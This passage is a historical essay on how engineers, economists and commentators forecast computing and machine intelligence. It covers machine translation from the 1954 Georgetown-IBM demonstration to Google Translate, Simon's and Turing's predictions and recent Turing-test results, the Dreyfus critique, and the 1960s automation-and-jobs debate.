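# How economists and engineers forecast the future of computing and machine intelligence

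## What forecasts about computers claim, and who makes them

Technology forecasting tries to predict what machines will be able to do, when people will use them, and how they will affect work and income. People have made such forecasts about computers since about 1950, when computers were only a few years old. Most of the forecasts have come from three groups: engineers, economists, and a mix of journalists, politicians and popular authors. These groups have often failed to address one another's claims because they were predicting different things.

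On 14 November 1957 in Pittsburgh, Herbert Simon addressed the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to plan production and other business operations. He had prepared the talk with the computer scientist Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon told the diners that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that within ten years one of them would be world chess champion. His evidence was a handful of working programs. Simon won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, as the economics blog Conversable Economist notes in reprinting much of the speech.

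Outside the profession, people worried about wages. Two years before the speech, a trade magazine, Computers and Automation (1955), had asked its readers "how should a man earn his living if a machine takes his job away?" Its editors filled much of that issue with a report by the car workers' union, an address by the US Secretary of Labor and a *New York Times* article announcing a "Fantastic Robot Era". An economist would want to know whether the thinking machine would cost less than the clerk, how many firms would buy one, and where the clerk would work next, but neither the speech nor the headline settled these questions.

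### Three groups of forecasters

Engineers and computer scientists usually predict a feasibility date, when a machine can first do a task, whatever the cost. They know the machines best, but they also have the most to gain from optimism, since a promising forecast brings in money. According to the reference site History of Information, participants in a 1954 translation demonstration claimed that the problem would be solved within a few years, which encouraged governments to invest in the field. Engineers also risk their reputation with colleagues when they make forecasts. The mathematician Richard Bellman attacked Simon and Newell's 1957 predictions in print, and in their *Letter to the Editor* (1958) they summed up the charge as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" before answering it point by point.

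Economists mostly forecast the effects of computers on output per hour worked, wages, and the number of jobs in an occupation, and leave forecasts of the technology itself to others. They tend to start from how these quantities have moved before. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will progress much as it has in the past, and warns that its method is unlikely to give reasonable results if progress becomes much faster. The bureau considered adjusting each industry for artificial intelligence (AI) but decided against it because it lacked the data, calling such adjustments "highly speculative". Official economists lose credibility if they revise their forecasts for every new technology, but their caution means that the forecasts will be late to reflect a real break in the trend.

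Public commentators are the most loosely defined of the three groups, and include reporters, union leaders, politicians, government commissions and writers of popular books. They predict how people will live, with forecasts of mass unemployment, a short working week or robots in the kitchen. A striking prediction can win them readers, votes or a stronger position in wage talks, and a wrong one seldom does them much harm, because few people go back to check it. Few people check professional forecasts either. When the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy reviewed past long-range forecasting exercises, it found no sign that the people who ran or funded even the best-known ones had ever checked the results.

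### Four claims, worked through machine translation

The forecast "Computers will translate Russian" can be a claim about feasibility (a machine can do it), cost (a machine can do it cheaply enough to be profitable), adoption (people ordinarily use machines to do it), or economic effect (the economy measurably changes as a result). Each claim needs its own evidence, and they can come true decades apart.

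On 7 January 1954, in New York, IBM and Georgetown University used an IBM 701 computer to translate more than sixty Russian sentences into English. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), explains that the machine stored a glossary of 250 Russian words, some with numbered tags, and followed six rules for handling the tags. For example, the Russian for "major general" puts the two words in the opposite order. A tag on the second word made the machine check the first for a matching tag, and if it found one, it printed the pair in reverse order. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist in charge, said the team had "definitely established" that machine translation was feasible. He expected working translation in important fields of several languages in "five, perhaps three years", and thought that scientific literature might need as many as a hundred rules.

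The team had established something narrower. The linguists supplied the test sentences, the glossary and the rules, and six rules were enough for every sentence. John Hutchins (2004), a historian of machine translation, found that all the press accounts recognised how small the experiment was but still repeated Dostert's predictions. The *Georgetown-IBM experiment* archive of that coverage includes a Toronto headline reading "Electronic translations possible in five years".

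Twelve years later the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, which advised the US government, wrote that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect" (ALPAC 1966). The committee wanted translation of ordinary scientific prose with no human editing afterwards, which was more than Dostert had shown. It granted that machines had produced excellent output from simple or selected text, but thought this of no practical significance. Both verdicts could be right, though they look opposed, because when a task becomes feasible depends on how one defines it.

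ALPAC's sharper criticism was about cost. Since February 1964 the US Air Force had been running a Russian-to-English system in Ohio that produced about 100,000 words a working day, which human editors then corrected. *Machine Translation at the Foreign Technology Division, U.S. Air Force Systems Command*, an appendix to the committee's National Academies report, lists the prices per 1,000 Russian words: about $36 by machine, $40 by the division's own translators and $33 by outside contractors. The contractors' price included overhead, while the machine price left out both overhead and equipment. Another government translation service could do the same volume faster for less than half the price, and documents sent through the machine system took 109 days on average. In tests on physics texts that ALPAC cites, readers of the edited machine translation were 11 percent slower than readers of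 a human translation, and their comprehension was 13 percent lower. A large customer was therefore using machine translation every day before it was economical, so the four claims need not come true in order.

Machine translation did not come into wide ordinary use until the web. The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey picks out the online service Babel Fish in 1997, Google Translate in 2006 and its phone app in 2010. Google rebuilt its system around neural networks in 2016. Rose Yao, a Google vice president, reported in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (2026) that each month more than a billion people used the company's services to translate about a trillion words. That is some 300,000 times the Air Force machine's daily output, every day. Dostert's forecast period ended in 1959, so his forecast of adoption was roughly half a century too early. Better software explains only part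 of the change. An Air Force analyst in 1964 could send a document to a human translator instead, but someone looking at a foreign web page would usually have had no other translation, so a free, rough one was worth having.

Economic effects are harder to determine, and findings vary with the data studied. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu found in *Does machine translation affect international trade?* that a new translation system on eBay raised exports by 10.9 percent. Yet economists had found little evidence of AI in aggregate productivity figures, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of their work, *AI Improves Translation, Facilitates International Trade*. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment did worse where people took up Google Translate more. Frey puts the shortfall at about 28,000 jobs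 between 2010 and 2023.

That shortfall is the gap between what happened and an estimate of what would have happened without the software, so it does not mean that the profession shrank by 28,000. Official figures reported by the language-industry site Slator put the number of American interpreters and translators at 68,200 in 2016, and a later Slator article gives 78,300 for 2023. The number fell to 75,300 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. Even if the whole 28,000 is right, it would be too small to notice in a national total of some 170 million jobs. If a forecaster had said in 1954 that machine translation would change the economy, nobody could judge the forecast without knowing which part of the economy it meant.

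### Forecasts, visions and horizons

A forecast is a statement about the future that is precise enough for someone to judge true or false, or that carries a probability. A vision describes a possible or desired future without a fixed date or test. Simon's speech contained both. His claim that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years was a forecast, and it failed, since IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, forty years after the speech. His claim that machines would handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future" was a vision, because it set no date by which it could be tested.

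A forecast needs a clearly defined outcome as well as a date. Open Philanthropy quotes a prediction from 1964 that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. A prediction from 1972 that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 has no such ambiguity. Dostert's statement falls in between, because it gives a date but refers to "important functional areas" that nobody had listed. Most of the old long-range forecasts also do not state how confident the forecaster was, so a reader cannot tell a firm expectation from a guess. Later forecasters gave probabilities and graded them with measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

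Official projections are hard to judge as forecasts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used its 2016 figures to project 80,300 interpreters and translators by 2026, as Slator reported. That projection has a number and a date, but the bureau describes its projections as what would happen under stated assumptions and "not intended to be a forecast". Strictly speaking, a miss may therefore show only that an assumption failed. The 2024 count was 5,000 short of the 2026 figure with two years to go, and the bureau then projected only 76,600 such jobs by 2034.

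The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to. Dostert's horizon was three to five years and Simon's was ten. Many of the best-documented modern forecasts come from the Good Judgment Project tournaments and had horizons of one to six months. Direct evidence about ten-year forecasts takes ten years to collect, and Open Philanthropy points out that skill at forecasting a few months ahead is weak evidence of skill at forecasting ten years ahead.

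Expert surveys, including those that use the Delphi method, usually summarise the answers with a median and a quartile range. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's replies in between. Suppose eleven experts are asked when a machine will first do some job, and they answer 2030, 2032, 2035, 2036, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060, 2080, 2100 and never. The median is the middle answer, 2045. The quartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, runs from 2035 to 2080. An average cannot be calculated because one answer is "never". The quartile range measures how far the experts disagree with one another, not how unsure each of them is, and it can be narrow even when the experts are wrong about the date.

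### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts about computers can affect what they predict, because the people who decide what to fund, buy and study may act on them. Forecasting an eclipse, by contrast, doesn't change when it happens. A forecast is self-fulfilling if people's reaction to it helps make it true, and self-defeating if their reaction helps make it false.

ALPAC's report is the clearest candidate for the first kind. The committee saw no early prospect of machine translation. According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, its report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and spread the message that machine translation was hopeless. Losing the money delayed the technology further, though by how much is uncertain, because the systems that eventually succeeded learned from enormous quantities of text and ran on computers that no research grant could have bought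 in 1966. The optimistic forecasts of 1954 drew money in, which can speed up work, but the problem was harder than its backers had supposed and the forecasts still did not come true on schedule.

Publishing an employment projection could make it more or less accurate, because people act on it. Students, parents and careers advisers use the Bureau of Labor Statistics projections to choose training, and the bureau publishes them partly for that purpose. If it projected a steep fall in demand for translators, young people might avoid the profession, and employers might then run short of staff and raise pay. A warning of mass unemployment can defeat itself more thoroughly, if a government believes it and prevents the unemployment through spending and retraining. Afterwards the warning looks the same as one that was mistaken, so anyone who grades it has to find out what people did in response.

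### A dated outline, 1950 to 2026

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1950 | The British mathematician Alan Turing publishes "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", with predictions for the end of the century |
| 1954 | IBM and Georgetown University demonstrate machine translation |
| 1957 | Simon predicts a computer chess champion within ten years |
| 1964 | The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, publishes a long-range Delphi study |
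| 1965 | The engineer Gordon Moore predicts that the number of components on a chip will keep doubling |
| 1966 | ALPAC reports on translation; a US national commission reports on automation and jobs |
| 1987 | The economist Robert Solow remarks that computers are everywhere except in the productivity statistics |
| 1997 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov; Babel Fish offers translation on the web |
| 2005 | The psychologist Philip Tetlock publishes the scored record of hundreds of expert forecasters |
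| 2006 | Google Translate opens |
| 2016 | Google moves Translate to neural networks |
| 2025 | The research group METR charts AI progress by the length of task a system can complete |
| 2026 | The Bureau of Labor Statistics adds categories of exposure to AI to its ten-year job projections |

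## Engineers' predictions from early working programs

Many engineers of the 1950s and 1960s based their forecasts on programs that already ran, as Dostert did when he promised machine translation and Simon did when he promised a chess champion. They started from a program that performed a small version of a task. Its method looked general, since nothing in it seemed to depend on the task being small, and progress had been fast, since no such program had existed a few years earlier. They concluded that the same method would soon handle the full task.

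The conclusion also depends on difficulty growing slowly as the task gets bigger, a premise forecasters seldom wrote down. Newell and Simon came close to stating it in a 1958 paper with the programmer J. C. Shaw. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, their best-known critic, quotes them as saying that "only moderate extrapolation is required" to get from existing programs to the problem-solving power they had predicted.

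Chess shows how predictions from early programs can go wrong. If a player has 30 legal moves in every position, a program that examines every line of play must consider 900 positions to search two moves ahead (one by each side), 810,000 to search four and 729 million to search six. Each further move multiplies the work by 30, so a computer twice as fast can search only about a fifth of a move further in the same time.

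In checkers the premise held much better. Captures are compulsory and pieces block one another, so a program can follow some lines up to twenty moves ahead. Arthur Samuel of IBM had a checkers program that played "a fairly interesting game" by 1955, and an improved version later beat a former champion of Connecticut. A prediction in 1955 that the program would lead to a strong player would have been right. But early programs played both games poorly, so observers had little basis for predicting which would improve quickly.

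### Turing's forecast for the year 2000

Alan Turing made the most exact of the early forecasts by estimating the size of the job, since he had no working program to extrapolate from. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place. In the version later researchers made standard, a person and a machine both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

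Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He expected these computers to have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes. He also expected that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

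Turing based his storage figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end and thought most of that capacity probably held visual memories, which a typed conversation would hardly need. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹. He thought existing machines were probably fast enough, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The remaining problem was writing the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people might finish the job in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a quicker method, and suggested programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it. He admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his forecast and that the real test was to wait until the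 end of the century and run the experiment.

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen eventually ran Turing's test, but they began with a simpler game in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is a person. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that OpenAI's model GPT-4 passed in 49.7 percent of games with its best instructions. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), interrogators took GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time and real humans 67 percent of the time. These scores do not settle Turing's forecast, because his interrogator compares two players side by side.

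Jones and Bergen released their first results from the three-party game in 2025, followed by the journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). In 1,023 games of up to five minutes, students and paid online participants questioned a human and a machine at once. Some models received only a short instruction to seem human, with background facts about the experiment. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Turing had forecast that interrogators would succeed no more than 70 percent of the time.

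| System | Interrogators who chose correctly | Within Turing's limit? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 27% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 44% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 62% | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 64% | Yes |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 77% | No |
| GPT-4o without persona | 79% | No |

Jones and Bergen set a harder standard than Turing did, counting a model as passing only if interrogators did no better than chance. The models needed the persona to meet that standard but not to meet Turing's. The student group taken alone was an exception, because it correctly identified the two models without a persona 72 and 74 percent of the time, slightly more often than Turing's standard allows. That standard is low enough that ELIZA came within three points of meeting it among the online participants. In earlier three-party tests, interrogators had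 correctly identified older language models more than 90 percent of the time, so Turing's forecast came true after about 75 years instead of 50.

Turing was right about the hardware. By about 2000, ordinary personal computers had the 125 megabytes of memory he expected, but nobody could write the program. The models that passed are also far larger than he thought necessary. Llama 3.1's 405 billion adjustable numbers, at 16 bits each, take up about 6,500 times his figure, though a smaller model might also have passed. His suggestion of teaching the machine has held up better, because engineers train language models on text instead of writing their knowledge in by hand.

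Interrogators often fail to identify recent models even when games last longer than five minutes. When Jones and Bergen extended the game to fifteen minutes, participants chose correctly 41 percent of the time against GPT-5 and 83 percent against ELIZA. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail in Finnish, which has less training text than English and differs greatly between its formal and everyday forms. In games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, judges gave 36 final verdicts on ChatGPT 5.2, of which 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on style did worst, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human.

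Turing's other prediction, that educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, has been less accurate. People still dispute whether machines think, even after machines have passed his test. Turing imagined interrogators asking for a sonnet, a sum or a chess move. In the five-minute games, only 12 percent tested knowledge or reasoning, while 61 percent made small talk, and not knowing something was one of the better signs that a player was human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game measures how humanlike a machine seems rather than how intelligent it is.

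### Simon and Newell's four predictions

In his 1957 banquet speech, Simon extrapolated from working programs. According to extracts on Conversable Economist, he admitted that examples were "still very few" and then listed most of them. One program learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, one played fair checkers, and several could play chess at a rudimentary level. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music in the style of Palestrina, and "a competent judge" had told Simon that the music was aesthetically interesting.

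The main evidence for these predictions was the Logic Theorist, a program Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote to find proofs in formal logic. It used heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but guarantee nothing. Gigerenzer and Goldstein explain in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that the program compared what it had so far with the theorem to be proved and chose steps that reduced the difference. It proved 38 of 52 theorems taken from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected a paper its makers submitted with the program as co-author. The logician Hao Wang later wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics. The Logic Theorist's success was therefore weak evidence that heuristics would enable computers to do harder mathematics.

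Simon based four predictions for the ten years ending in November 1967 on these programs and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". He predicted that a computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

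The chess prediction came true in substance thirty years late, with Deep Blue's win in 1997, though that match was not for the world title. The early chess programs had been weaker than they sounded. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a reduced board, and a year later an IBM program managed two "passable amateur games". Newell, Shaw and Simon announced in 1958 that they had written a program that played chess, but elsewhere described it as not fully debugged. According to Dreyfus, it lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a human player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move, and hoped to find the heuristics that make this possible. Deep Blue succeeded by a different method, searching about 200 million positions a second.

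For the **theorem**, the date depends on how much of the work the computer must do and how important the result must be. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, but they devised the proof and used a computer to check its many cases. In 1996 a program by William McCune found a proof of the Robbins conjecture by itself, settling a question from the 1930s in a minor area of algebra. The first result that was clearly both important and a machine's own work came in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The complexity theorist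 Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called this the year's most important result in the field so far. If the theorem must be both important and the machine's own work, the prediction came true 59 years late. Someone who takes "discover" to mean that the machine must also think of the question could still say it has not come true, since people had posed both of these questions.

It is impossible to say exactly when the **music** prediction came true, because Simon did not say which critics, or how many, had to be persuaded. On a loose reading, the competent judge of the ILLIAC's music had nearly fulfilled it before the speech. A better candidate is the composer David Cope's program, which wrote pieces in the style of dead composers. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon took one of them for real Bach, but they were judging whether it sounded like Bach, not whether it was good.

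The **psychology** prediction missed its deadline but later came partly true. As late as 1969, Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies was running no computer simulations of thought, even though its co-founder favoured the new approach. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found one reason in the Center's annual reports, which showed that debugging and maintenance took up 56 of the 83 hours a week that its computer was in use in 1965–66. Psychologists began to describe memory and reasoning as information processing in the late 1970s, once they had small computers of their own. That vocabulary fits Simon's clause about qualitative statements, but most psychological theories have never been programs. Unlike the other three predictions, this one was about whether a profession would adopt an approach, and some of Simon's colleagues at his own university declined to do so for years.

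Simon never conceded that his predictions had failed. In 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, wrote to ask where he had published the one about chess. Simon advised reading the whole article to understand the reasons for the predictions, which he said had nothing to do with the Turing test (Rapaport and Simon 1998). He regarded them as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in an equivalent position, for the same reasons. He did not say what he counted as success, but it cannot have included the dates, since even chess had taken four times as long as he had allowed. As a list of what computers would eventually do, the four predictions had held up well by 1998 and hold up better now.

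### The first-step fallacy

Richard Bellman attacked the predictions within months. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958) opens by mockingly advising anyone who wants to be a prophet with honour in their own country to follow the "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. Bellman had reason to doubt that methods scale smoothly, having coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" for problems that grow explosively as one adds variables.

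Bellman also thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully defining those words. Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what the words mean when applied to human behaviour, but this gave no way to check the claim. Turing had avoided the difficulty by calling the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposing a game that could be scored instead.

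The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, wrote that the strong feeling among its researchers that a working system was close had been an illusion. They had solved many problems quickly, but those were "just the simplest ones", and the few that remained were very hard. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, credits Bar-Hillel with naming the "first step fallacy", the mistake of treating limited early success as a sign that the last step will succeed too.

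Dreyfus had already made the case at length in 1965, in a paper for the RAND Corporation. In each of game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, he found early success on simple tasks or poor work on complex ones, followed by diminishing returns. Some short-range forecasts had already failed. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, expected machines to be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. In 1957 another researcher had promised that within about two years a device would read a whole printed page. Bar-Hillel collected such failures, yet in 1959 he passed on an estimate of five years for a reliable print reader, which was also too short. In 1976 Ray Kurzweil's company introduced a machine that read ordinary print.

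So far Dreyfus was criticising an inference, and the record supports him. He went on to argue that digital computers could not reach the goal itself. A chess player, he said, first notices that some part of the board looks promising or dangerous, because of a vague awareness of the whole position, and only then counts out the possible moves. A computer can count, but in Dreyfus's view it could not have the vague awareness. Giving it a definition of "danger" would not help, because whether a piece is in danger depends on other features of the position, and defining those features would require the idea of danger again, so the program's definition would have to be either crude or circular.

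On this basis Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities by whether a digital computer could perform them. He thought it could manage rote learning, word-by-word translation, checkers and simple logic. He expected only limited success with chess and other complex formal problems, and none with understanding language in context or recognising varied, distorted patterns, which would need "computers of an entirely different sort". Armstrong and colleagues include Dreyfus's criticism among the five predictions they examine in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

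The sharpest reply came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked a later article in which, by Papert's account, Dreyfus doubted that a computer-controlled arm could move fast enough to play ping-pong. He mainly objected that Dreyfus concluded no algorithm could exist because he could not imagine one himself. Papert also defended Simon against charges he called defamatory. He reported that some colleagues saw no point in this because other people in the field really had made false claims.

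Later results have supported Papert on this point. In 1967 an MIT program, Mac Hack, beat Dreyfus at chess, and in 2024 a robot arm from Google DeepMind beat amateur players at table tennis. In the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) reviewed the four areas where Dreyfus had seen stagnation and judged that neural networks outperformed humans in all of them except problem solving. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have weakened that exception.

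Dreyfus was more accurate about methods than about limits. Heuristics copied from human experts did not produce general intelligence, and progress in language and vision came from networks that learn patterns from examples. Wollowski notes that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, uses pattern recognition to evaluate positions, which resembles the first half of what Dreyfus said a chess player does. Dreyfus had quoted the engineer Claude Shannon's wish for a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", and took it to mean that digital machines would be inadequate. Engineers got much of what Shannon wanted by running neural networks as software on digital computers.

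## The 1960s automation alarm and the economists' answer

While Simon and Newell predicted what computers would be able to do, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener predicted how they would affect wages and jobs. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He expected machines that sense their surroundings and correct their own errors to take over much factory work. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints a 1948 passage in which he called these machines "mechanical slaves" and argued that people who compete with slave labour have to accept its conditions.

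Two years later, in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener turned the argument into a forecast. In a passage reproduced on the blog Rough Type, he called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor" and predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". His argument holds for a worker whose whole job a machine can do for less than a living wage. It does not show that total employment must fall, because factory owners or their customers still have the saved wages to spend, and their spending can pay for other work. The economists later based their answer on this point.

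In peacetime, Wiener expected the new machines to take ten to twenty years to come into full use. According to a 1950 news report on the website Afflictor, he thought a war with Russia would bring the age of the "automatic man" in less than five years. Time's *Come the Revolution* explains his reasoning: the armed forces would take enormous numbers of men, and the machines that replaced them would keep the jobs afterwards because they were cheaper. That war never came, so the wartime forecast can't be tested. The twenty years in his peacetime forecast ended in 1970, when American unemployment was about 5 percent, far below its level in the 1930s. Wiener had written in the early 1960s, however, that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural".

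By then a recession had drawn wide attention to the idea. American unemployment rose from 5.0 percent in June 1959 to 7.1 percent in May 1961. Conversable Economist quotes a February 1961 *Time* article, "The Automation Jobless", which said that many labour experts blamed machines for much of the unemployment. In the May 1961 speech that proposed a moon landing, President Kennedy also asked Congress to pay for retraining several hundred thousand workers, partly because automation had made their skills obsolete.

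### Cybernation and the Triple Revolution

In *Cybernation*, the social scientist Donald Michael (1962) adapted the title word from Wiener's "cybernetics" as a single name for automatic devices that sense and move things and computers that calculate and decide. His main technical forecast was that within two decades machines outside the laboratory would do "a credible job of original thinking", as good as the thinking employers expected of most middle-level staff, but no business had such a machine in 1982.

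Michael based several job forecasts on this. Displaced factory workers would find few jobs in services, because shops and offices would automate too. Many middle managers would lose their jobs or their rank as computers took over routine decisions. Doctors would hand over much of their diagnosis to computers, and lawyers much of their legal searching. Computers that recognised fingerprints could replace bank tellers, and he saw no reason to doubt that such computers would exist within twenty years. The Labor Department economists Carey and Kasunic (1982) found that there were many more jobs for bank tellers and cashiers in 1980 than the department had projected.

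Michael's evidence came mostly from striking cases. In 1960 the Census Bureau needed 50 statisticians for tabulations that had taken 4,100 in 1950. The Bell telephone system handled 50 percent more calls than ten years earlier with only 10 percent more staff. In both cases machines reduced the labour needed for a given amount of work, but the telephone system's staff still grew because the number of calls had grown. Sympathetic readers went further than Michael. A writer in Dissent's *Cybernation* thought the question would very soon be whether industrial workers had any hours of work at all.

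The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum that March about simultaneous revolutions in cybernation, weapons and human rights. Its signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Robert Heilbroner, the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin and the car worker James Boggs. They argued that computers and self-regulating machines formed a system of "almost unlimited productive capacity" that needed less and less human labour.

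The memorandum contained several testable forecasts. Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, and the committee expected it to rise faster. It expected no substantial fall in Black unemployment. It also said that "no significant job creation" would take place in the private sector in coming years if services were automated, as many authorities anticipated. To support this last forecast, the committee calculated that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957 to 1962 "through its own efforts", excluding private jobs that the committee credited to public spending.

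The forecasts about jobs failed quickly. Private employers added more than 13 million jobs between 1964 and 1975, far more than government orders could explain. Unemployment among non-white workers fell from 9.8 percent in 1964 to between 6 and 7 percent in 1969.

The committee's reasoning was less crude than its forecasts. It argued that because people without jobs cannot buy what the machines make, tying incomes to jobs had become the main limit on production. It therefore proposed an adequate income for everyone as a right, with public works, housing and education programmes during the transition. It calculated that national output had to grow by $30 billion a year, roughly 5 percent, just to keep unemployment from rising. Mainstream economists used nearly the same figure, but disagreed with the committee about whether the government could bring about that much growth and whether firms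 would then hire people.

### Bell's criticism and Michael's reply

Daniel Bell, a sociologist at Columbia University, attacked both Michael and the committee in "The Bogey of Automation", which The New York Review of Books published in August 1965. He thought that automation's economic effects did not break with those of earlier mechanisation, and that no one could prove technological change was accelerating. He agreed that unemployment was serious but denied that automation had caused it.

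Bell wanted to judge automation by totals instead of examples. Output per hour in the private economy had risen by 2 percent a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3 percent a year since, but the fastest gains, 5.7 percent a year, were in farming, where surplus workers were leaving for factory jobs. Because farms had hardly needed these workers, output per hour rose when they left, even without new machines. In manufacturing, where automatic factories were supposed to be arriving, the postwar rate was only 2.5 percent.

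Bell also cited a Labor Department study of 36 large industries. It found no likely use for computers in 16 of them over the next decade and only office uses in six more. The other 14 might use computers to control production, but eight of those, such as oil refining, were already highly mechanised. The federal government, the heaviest user of automation, had surveyed ten agencies with 1,325,000 employees. Computers had displaced 1,628 of them over three years, and at most 2 percent of those displaced, about 33 people, had lost their jobs. Bell explained that the government was expanding rapidly and could move people to other work, which limits how far the example applies to other employers.

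In a reply that The New York Review of Books printed in November, Michael objected that national averages would hide a change that was only beginning. He quoted the Secretary of Labor's remark that a man with one foot on a hot stove and the other in a freezer is comfortable on average. He added that no model could predict how fast an industry would adopt computers, so Bell's confident figures for 36 industries were speculation. He had also written that cybernation would "disrupt" the labour market, choosing that word to include people who kept their jobs but whose work changed in content and status.

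Bell replied in the same issue of The New York Review of Books that if nobody could predict adoption, Michael had no basis for predicting it either. On the evidence of 1965, Bell had the stronger argument. The committee had claimed that automation was already causing high unemployment, and a cause that large should have shown up in the productivity figures. Michael was right about averages, but his point supported only the weaker claim that trouble might come later.

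### The National Commission and the pace of change

Senators began drafting bills for an official inquiry in July 1963. The earliest, in the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), called the readjustment of displaced workers "a major problem facing the Nation". In August 1964 Congress created a commission to assess the pace of technological change, identify the jobs and places it would affect over the next ten years, and recommend what government, employers and unions should do. In *Confronting Automation*, the historian Andrew McGee describes how the Johnson administration turned to economists for guidance during this "automation panic".

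The fourteen members included Bell, the MIT economist Robert Solow, and Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers. Wiener had warned Reuther years earlier in a letter (*Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*). Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM joined after another member died and dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company sold them.

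In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress rejected the view that a glut of productivity was about to make employment obsolete ("We dissent from this view"). The commission found that technological change had sped up and might speed up further, but it expected no sharp break in the next decade. It noted that even steady growth could feel revolutionary, since output per hour doubles in 36 years at 2 percent a year and in about 24 years at 3 percent.

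To estimate how soon a new technology could affect the economy, the Commission used Frank Lynn's study of 20 major innovations. Lynn measured the years from basic discovery to the start of commercial development, and from then until the first product or process reached the market.

| Period | Discovery to commercial development | Development to introduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 years | 7 years | 37 years |
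| 1920–1944 | 16 years | 8 years | 24 years |
| 1945–1964 | 9 years | 5 years | 14 years |

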